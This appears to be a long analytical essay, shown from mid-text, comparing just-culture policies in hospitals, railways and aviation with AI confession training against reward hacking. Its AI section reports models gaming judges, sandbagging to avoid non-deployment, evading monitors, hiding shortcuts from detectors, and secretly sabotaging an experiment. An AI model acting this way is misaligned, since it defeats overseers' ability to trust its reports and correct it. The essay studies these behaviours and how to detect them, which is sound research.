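| Jury, March 2022 | Not guilty of reckless homicide, but guilty of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect |
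| Judge, May 2022 | Three years' probation |

The district attorney listed 18 acts that amounted to gross neglect. According to the law firm Conn Kavanaugh, Vaught missed or disregarded four warnings that vecuronium causes paralysis, and did not scan the drug or Murphey's wristband. Vaught said no scanner was available, nurses used overrides every day, and Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days.

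Under Marx's scheme, selecting the wrong drug from a list was human error, and a routine override was at most at-risk behaviour. Vaught's failure to heed the warnings is harder to classify, because it was reckless only if she noticed them and carried on. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Criminal negligence generally means failing to notice a serious risk that the person should have noticed, so a court can punish conduct for which a just-culture policy prescribes coaching.

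Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught. Even if it had consoled her, kept her on and redesigned the cabinet, the district attorney could still have brought the case, because only the state can limit its own power to prosecute. Denmark did so for aviation, but its law excluded accidents and so would not have covered a death. Kentucky passed a law in March 2024 that protects health workers from criminal liability for harm caused by an act or omission in providing care, with exceptions for wilful or malicious conduct.

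Someone has to decide when such exceptions apply. Dekker points out that a 2003 European directive barred states from taking legal action against people who report incidents, except for gross negligence, but left each state's courts to decide what counted as gross negligence. Some countries have a judge screen cases before prosecution, or place an aviation prosecutor inside the regulator. The second arrangement brings expertise, but also creates a conflict of interest if the regulator's poor oversight contributed to the incident.

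### Whether reporting fell after the verdict

Many organizations predicted that the verdict would make nurses hide their mistakes. AACN (2022), an association of critical-care nurses, said four days after the conviction that it would harm timely and honest reporting. This prediction is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that reporting declined.

*This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with eight nurses at one teaching hospital between May and July 2022. The nurses thought the case would make colleagues reluctant to report errors. Several described discipline, or threats of it, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Some had stopped accepting spoken orders from doctors, even when waiting for a written order delayed treatment. These accounts are good evidence of fear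 and suggest that fear can make care worse. But the study did not count error reports, and eight nurses who came forward to discuss a notorious case may not be typical.

The limited evidence on the number of reports instead suggests an increase. A year after the verdict, Becker's Hospital Review interviewed leaders of four hospital groups for *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction?* Leaders at two of them, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, said that staff were reporting more errors, but neither group gave a count. Hackensack had made its reporting software easier to use and begun rewarding staff who reported minor hazards, and falling COVID-19 numbers had given people more time to fill in forms. Reporting evidently did not collapse everywhere, but it might have risen further without the verdict.

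The closest thing to a measured effect comes from Dutch aviation. Dekker cites a 2002 article in *The Controller*, a magazine for air traffic controllers, according to which incident reports fell by 50% after prosecutors took controllers to court over a near miss. Dekker does not give the number of reports, the period or a comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the case caused. In New Zealand, pilots began to disable their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors obtained a recording from a fatal crash in 1995. This is stronger evidence than a survey, because the pilots acted on their fear and safety information was lost.

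Researchers could still test the effect of the Vaught verdict, because many hospitals use barcode scanners that log some medication errors automatically. If the share of those errors that nurses also reported fell after March 2022, the verdict would be a plausible cause. There would be no unaffected hospitals for comparison, since every American nurse could have heard of the verdict at about the same time. Kentucky's law offers a better comparison, because researchers could check whether that share later rose more in Kentucky than in neighbouring states.

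### Adoption in name only

Some American hospitals overstated how far they had adopted just culture, and an English study found that many staff had never heard of it. Tasker and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers at one hospital trust. Only three of the 20 knew the term, and each defined it differently. Two consultants (the most senior grade of doctor) who led the trust's investigations into serious incidents had never heard of just culture.

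This does not prove that the trust blamed people. The researchers also watched five meetings that reviewed incidents or deaths. Participants did not name the staff involved and looked for organizational causes, and the chair usually began by saying the aim was not to attribute blame. People may behave better when researchers are watching, but the meetings suggest that a hospital can practise much of just culture without using the term.

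Junior doctors were still afraid. Four interviewees mentioned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor whom an English court had convicted of manslaughter after a child's death. Some feared racial discrimination, or blame for problems the organization had caused. No doctor below consultant grade attended the trust-wide meetings that the researchers observed, so those with most to fear had little chance to see how their seniors discussed mistakes. The researchers studied one trust and did not interview nurses, so their findings cannot show how common this fear is, but they do show why a policy document or a well-run meeting is not enough evidence that staff feel safe.

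*Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations* (van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) followed two Dutch hospitals and three Dutch mental health organizations that had volunteered for a pilot. The national health inspectorate had requested the research and let each organization choose its own project. One held "safety cafés" where staff talked about their mistakes, another ran workshops for incident investigators, and a third discussed patients' care at weekly meetings. These projects may all be worthwhile, but they are so different that the term "just culture" gives little idea of what an organization does.

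Staff in the pilot doubted they could be fully open when the inspectorate or a medical court might take up the case. One participant compared this threat to a sword of Damocles. After serious incidents, senior managers worried about the organization's reputation and looked for an individual to hold responsible. Yet some staff thought an open conversation meant never mentioning individual responsibility. This was a particular problem at an organization where professionals had crossed patients' sexual boundaries. Investigating the system is useful after such an incident, but it is no reason to avoid asking what a particular person did.

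### What injured patients are owed

Most research on just culture is about whether it is fair to staff. In *Improving responses to safety incidents*, Cribb, O'Hara and Waring (2022) argue that justice after a patient is harmed can mean at least three things: a deserved penalty, a shared effort to find and correct the causes, or repair of the damage to people and their trust. These can conflict. When a hospital blames its systems, staff may feel fairly treated while the patient concludes that everyone, including senior managers, has escaped responsibility.

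Cribb and colleagues also note that evidence about what works cannot determine what is just. Even a large fall in injuries would not show that a hospital had treated an injured patient properly.

Reis-Dennis (2018), in *What 'Just Culture' doesn't understand about just punishment*, argues that clear recklessness and malice deserve resentful blame. A surgeon who leaves an operation at a crucial moment to take a personal phone call, for example, benefits from rules that restrain everyone in the hospital but doesn't accept the same restraint. The surgeon also shows contempt for the patient and for the colleagues who stayed. On this view, punishment restores the surgeon and the others to an equal footing, and treats the surgeon as a responsible person rather than a faulty part.

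On this view, Dekker's forward-looking accountability is inadequate because it covers only who should do what next. Marx's approach is also inadequate because Marx supports disciplining reckless staff only as a deterrent. If the data showed that penalties did not make patients safer, Marx would have no reason to keep them.

In practice, Reis-Dennis and Marx would both discipline the surgeon. They disagree more about outcomes. Reis-Dennis thinks a punishment may reasonably be harsher when the patient was hurt, and Marx rejects this. Reis-Dennis's argument also covers only clear wrongdoing, and most difficult cases are not clear. Reis-Dennis concedes that the safest hospital might be one that fails to treat people with this kind of respect, and leaves open whether real hospitals could punish fairly. Safety data cannot refute the moral claim, but they can show whether acting on it would make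 patients less safe.

Injured patients are also owed the truth, and they are unlikely to get it if staff are too frightened to speak. In the Vaught case, the nurse disclosed the error and the hospital left it out of its account to the medical examiner, so treating nurses more gently would not have prevented honesty. But Dekker acknowledges that rules that keep incident reports from prosecutors can also keep them from patients and families. A hospital can reduce this conflict by always telling patients what happened, whatever it decides about the staff.

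### When staff ignore known safe practices

Physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that hospitals had become too reluctant to hold people accountable. Their main example was hand washing. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009), Wachter writes that compliance at most hospitals was between 30% and 70%, and that hospitals invariably said they were trying to fix the system, even those with a gel dispenser every two feet. He adds that his hospital would suspend a doctor for failing to sign discharge paperwork, but a doctor who went five years without washing their hands would face no consequences.

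According to PSNet's *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for repeated failure to follow established safe practices, mostly suspension of the right to treat patients. They did not want to punish honest slips. Their proposal is compatible with just culture as Reason and Marx define it, since neither offers immunity to someone who keeps ignoring a known danger. Wachter and Pronovost were criticizing no-blame policies, or just-culture policies whose managers never use the disciplinary provisions. They had found no hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitual violations.

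Hand washing is a well-chosen example because hospitals can observe it directly. A hospital that punishes confessed medication errors may stop hearing about them, but it is less likely to lose information by punishing missed hand washing, which it can count without relying on staff to report it. The same reasoning does not apply to every rule. Nobody may find out that a nurse skipped a wristband check, for example, unless the nurse admits it.

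The article gives little evidence that penalties work. One physician replied with an anecdote about a hospital where compliance rose from 7% to between 85% and 90% after the chief executive began confronting people who had not washed their hands. If that is accurate, the chief executive's personal attention was enough, without suspensions. A trial could randomly assign hospitals to introduce penalties, then compare hand washing, laboratory-confirmed infections and error reports. If infections fell and reporting held steady, Wachter and Pronovost would be right about this rule. The trial would also have to check that hospitals applied the penalties to senior doctors, whom leaders in Pennsylvania thought less likely than other staff to face discipline.

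### Whether just culture has been properly tried

Supporters can answer many disappointing results by saying, sometimes correctly, that the organization never really had a just culture. If a hospital announces the policy but keeps dismissing nurses for honest mistakes, its injury rate can't show what happens when hospitals stop doing so. Marc Edwards's comparison of American hospitals has this weakness because it relied on each hospital's own statement that it had adopted just culture.

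The defence becomes untestable when people use the disappointing result itself as evidence that the culture was not just. Anyone who defines just culture as one in which people learn from mistakes can always say that a hospital with persistent injuries did not have it. Dekker told PSNet that just culture is "more a catchy title than something that we can really operationalize", and if he is right, no study could count for or against just culture.

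Site 4 of the railway pilots lies between these two cases. Derailments there fell no more than they did outside the pilot. The evaluators had observed problems at the site, such as a harsher disciplinary system, rather than inferring them from the derailments. But nobody had said in advance which problems would disqualify a pilot, and if derailments had fallen sharply, supporters might well have counted Site 4 as a success.

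To avoid this, researchers should define implementation before they see any data on harm, and have outsiders measure it. Tasker and colleagues list traits that could serve as a starting point, such as whether staff expect support during an investigation. The pass marks below are only illustrative, but a study would have to fix some like them at the start:

| What auditors check after a year | Possible pass mark |
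|---|---|
| Disciplinary files, with the patient's outcome hidden | Managers disciplined staff in under 5% of honest errors |
| Similar acts with different outcomes | Penalties were no harsher when the patient was hurt |
| Reckless acts and repeated violations | Managers responded in at least 90% of cases, whatever the person's rank |
| Confidential survey of frontline staff | At least 70% expect fair treatment after a mistake |

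The numbers of reports and injuries do not belong on this list, because they are results the policy is supposed to change. A test of restorative just culture would need different items, such as whether managers asked injured patients what they needed.

Suppose researchers randomly choose 20 of 40 hospitals to adopt a just-culture policy, and eight of the 20 pass an audit of whether they follow it. The main comparison should still be between all 20 adopters and the other 20, because the eight may have better managers. If harm does not fall among the 20 adopters, supporters could fairly say that most never carried out the policy. But hospital leaders would also learn that the policy is hard to carry out, which matters if they are deciding whether to adopt it. If 18 of the 20 passed and a sufficiently large record review found no fall in harm, supporters could no longer blame poor implementation.

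## Rewarding AI models for admitting misbehaviour

AI developers have a reporting problem too, because a model can cheat on a task without anyone noticing. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to solve this with something close to non-punitive reporting. After answering, the model writes a second output, a "confession", that reports how its answer broke instructions. The trainers reward the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward that its first answer earned by cheating. After this training, the model described its misbehaviour more clearly and more often. That doesn't mean it misbehaved less, and the most direct test of a similar method found no significant change in behaviour.

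### How confession training works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which an automatic message asks the model for a confession after it answers. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything ambiguous. A separate AI model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

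Barak and colleagues compare rewarding a model for admitting misbehaviour to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, except that it also keeps what it gained from the misbehaviour. None of the human programmes went this far. Denmark's aviation law gave people immunity even for some deliberate violations, but it only spared them a penalty.

### Why honesty should pay

Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating then earns five times as much reward on average, so training will favour it.

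The odds are different for the confession, where the model can either admit the cheating or deny it. If both pay the same when the judge accepts them, the condition is:

**chance that the judge verifies an honest admission > chance that it believes a false denial**

Even a judge that accepts half of all false denials will reward honesty more than lying, as long as it verifies more than half of the honest admissions. Barak and colleagues expect verification to be easy because a model that rigged a test can show how it did so, and checking one specific claim is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

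Letting the model keep its first reward is essential to the argument. Suppose each reward is worth 1 point, and the judge verifies 90% of honest admissions and believes 50% of false denials. A model that has just cheated successfully can then expect:

| Developer's rule | Honest admission | False denial |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps the reward for its answer | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| An admission cancels that reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

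Under the second rule, training would teach the model to deny all misbehaviour. The developer could restore the incentive to admit it by awarding more than 1.67 points for a verified admission, but the model might then start admitting to things it had not done.

The argument also depends on several assumptions:

- The model can tell that it cheated. Otherwise it has nothing to admit and no evidence to offer.
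- The judge rejects false admissions. If it accepts them, the easiest policy is to admit to everything.
- The model sometimes tries an honest confession during training. Reinforcement learning can't reward behaviour that never occurs.
- The judge is no easier to fool in the cases that matter. A cheat that got past the task judge might also get past a similar judge of confessions, so the chance that it believes a denial could be well above 50% in exactly those cases.

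In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this kind of incentive on small models. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. It earns a fixed reward for answering "correct", which is never checked, and a different reward for answering "buggy" with an input that exposes the bug. The model can therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still earn the fixed reward. By simple arithmetic, honesty should persist if the reward for exposing a bug, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the fixed reward.

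The results matched this prediction well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs just below it also recovered, because training made the models better at producing valid evidence. When the researchers instead rewarded honest verdicts at random, without checking the evidence, all nine runs below the threshold collapsed into bluffing.

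Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused the opposite problem. When the reward was three times the threshold, two models recognized 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. These models were judging programs rather than confessing to their own conduct, but the result suggests that rewarding admissions too heavily will produce false ones.

### What OpenAI's experiments found

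In the most informative experiment, OpenAI's researchers asked a model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence. A weaker model, which was bad at counting and so easy to fool, scored both the answers and the confessions. The model in training learned to write the required number after each sentence, regardless of the sentence's real length. In one letter, it put "(12)" after a sentence of 20 words. Its confession disclosed that it had labelled the sentences but had not met the word counts.

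During training, the weak judge gave the answers higher scores while their accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This is good evidence against the worry that a judge that wrongly accepts an answer will also accept the model's denial that it failed. The weak judge often missed a wrong word count by itself, but it could confirm the error once the confession pointed it out.

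Admissions and misbehaviour increased together in this experiment, much as reports and injuries could both rise in a hospital. The confessions probably did not cause the cheating, since the weak task judge is enough to explain it. OpenAI also trained a control model without confessions. Comparing how often the two models misbehaved would show whether confession training affects conduct, but OpenAI's post does not make that comparison. The training could make misbehaviour more or less common, because the same network produces both the answer and the confession, even though they are rewarded separately.

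Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. Each test looked for a particular kind of misbehaviour. A separate AI judge sorted the confessions by whether they:

- named the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective
- mentioned it without calling it a failure
- were unsure whether it had happened
- left it out
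- denied it

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely confessed to something it had not done. When the model had misbehaved, training led to more explicit confessions and fewer uncertain ones. Training therefore mainly made reports clearer rather than reducing lies. This is useful, but it seems closer to teaching workers to fill in a report form properly than to removing their fear of punishment.

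The earlier post's headline figure is that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers, including those that followed instructions. The capture rate, meaning the share of misbehaviour the model confessed to, is more relevant to anyone relying on confessions, but it also depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

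According to OpenAI, almost all the missed cases arose because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realized its mistake. This suggests, reassuringly, that deliberate lying was rare, at least in these tests. But the tests were designed to provoke bad answers, not necessarily to give the model a reason to lie in its confession. A tougher test would take a model that lies when asked about its conduct and check whether confession training stops the lying.

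Results on one test seemed to get worse after training, with fewer confessions counting as full admissions. The test measures sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. When the researchers read the confessions, they found mostly borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below 50%.

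The decline may therefore partly reflect strict marking. But the missing motive matters, because a developer needs to know whether a model can't solve a problem or is pretending it can't. Other checks may not reveal this either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, found that the model could underperform undetected when testers told it to evade its monitors.

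Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions "report on misalignment rather than preventing it". They add that a model may confess honestly to the problems developers ask about but omit those nobody thought to ask about.

### Whether honesty training changes behaviour

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, measured both admissions and conduct. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, meaning they trained it further, on 770 short exchanges about school-level questions. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it.

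The researchers then gave the model longer tasks in which it had to help a user while pursuing a second goal it had been told to hide. In one, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. Before the fine-tuning, the model always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards it almost always admitted having one, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

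The fine-tuning did not significantly change how often the model achieved the hidden goal or escaped a monitor. The researchers ran 20 attempts at each of four tasks, so by the standard formula they could have missed a change smaller than about 20 percentage points. Still, the model went from never admitting misbehaviour to nearly always admitting it, with no sign of a comparable change in its conduct.

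This test is limited because the hidden goals came from the model's instructions, so the model had to disobey its instructions to confess. The fine-tuning also made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with its system instructions, it followed the instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the new candour may therefore be disobedience. A goal that a model picked up during training might also be harder to draw out.

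Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered. A model trained only to admit errors that the researchers had inserted into the conversation revealed no details of its hidden goals. The benefit also mostly disappeared when they trained the model on hard questions it consistently got wrong, teaching it to call its answers false even though it apparently believed them. This honesty training seems to teach a model to report what it believes, which helps little with faults it does not recognize.

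Anthropic, another AI developer, tried honesty training more widely, on 32 models that researchers had made dishonest in various ways, according to the summary in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65%. These gains are large, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest, and the study measured what the models said rather than what they did.

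It is also hard to be sure that such models were lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that models trained to lie often do not believe the opposite of what they say. A model that believes a falsehood is mistaken rather than dishonest, and correcting it is different from making it candid. Honesty training may also fail to carry over to new situations. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to detect lies did barely better on unfamiliar kinds of lie than models that were only prompted.

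Developers could instead penalize misbehaviour whenever they detect it, which can work but can also teach models to hide it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training against a lie detector reduces deception under certain conditions, including that the detector catches a high proportion of lies. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), researchers penalized a coding model using a simple detector based on the words in the model's output. The model largely stopped writing comments in its code, the detector stopped catching the shortcuts, and cheating returned, appearing in 46% of the programs that passed their tests during training. A different detector, which the researchers had not used to penalize the model, still caught 96% of the shortcuts.

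Confession training avoids this problem by not penalizing what a confession reveals, but it leaves the reward for cheating in place. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how much that reward can matter. Two models cheated on 52% and 13% of a set of coding tasks after training that rewarded cheating, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary training in coding. A developer who never learns of the cheating will reward it anyway, so the promise not to penalize confessed cheating does further harm only when a confession exposes the cheating and the developer still rewards it.

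### Lessons from hospitals, railways and airlines

The human evidence suggests some precautions for AI developers, but only by analogy, and the analogy has limits. A nurse may hide an error because she fears for her job, a motive that a model may not have. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, observe that today's models seem sheepish when someone catches them cheating and then do it again, while a person would usually become defensive or cover it up. They also trained models on false conclusions that the models had reached themselves. This usually had nearly the same effect on honesty elsewhere as training on true conclusions, so it did not produce a general habit of deceit. If models have little urge to hide things, removing the penalty for admissions may achieve less with them than with nurses.

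The best-supported lesson is to measure misbehaviour independently of admissions, because the two can vary separately. In a case study by Anthropic, one model secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to and admitted it only when asked directly, while several others interfered without permission but said so. A count of voluntary admissions would have made the first model look the best behaved. Researchers can avoid this by building tests in which they can verify cheating directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), for example, uses puzzles with planted loopholes.

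Automatic monitors are another independent source, but their counts can mislead in the same way as incident reports. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. If that made the share of misbehaviour the monitors detected a quarter smaller, half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by a third rather than a half. Astra is probably better behaved, since it also did better on other tests, but the number of flags doesn't show by how much.

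Models will probably also fail to report faults they don't recognize, just as hospital staff often failed to report harm because they did not see it as harm. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that most missed confessions came from confusion. A larger reward for honesty would not help in these cases. Clearer instructions or a list of the kinds of shortcut that count as cheating might help, although a list would leave out problems that nobody had anticipated.

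On the railways, admissions brought the clearest benefit when crews admitted damaging a switch and the railway repaired it before the next train. The equivalent repair in the word-count experiment would be replacing the weak judge with a program that counts words. The model would keep its reward for the answers it had already confessed to, but the trick would stop working.

Developers may also find that the task itself encourages cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that models trained on easier coding problems cheated less. The difference remained when training lasted twice as long, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating. Telling a model not to cheat, like putting up a warning sign, leaves the task unchanged. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, such instructions reduced cheating in all five models,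 but by less than expected.

AI developers have a major advantage over hospitals because they can run controlled comparisons. They can copy a model, train the copies on the same tasks with and without confessions, and count the cheating in each. Sample size is also less of a problem than in record review, because an automated test can easily score the thousands of answers needed to detect a small fall in cheating.

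They would still need to repeat the training several times, because even thousands of answers from one run all share whatever was peculiar to that run. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, two runs just below the threshold differed only in their random starting conditions, but only one ended mostly honest.

A good trial would have three groups of runs: one without confessions, one with confessions that nobody acts on, and one in which developers use the confessions to repair the tasks and judges. An evaluator that never sees the confessions would measure cheating in all three. If cheating fell only in the third group, the benefit would come from the repairs, and collecting confessions without acting on them would not be enough.
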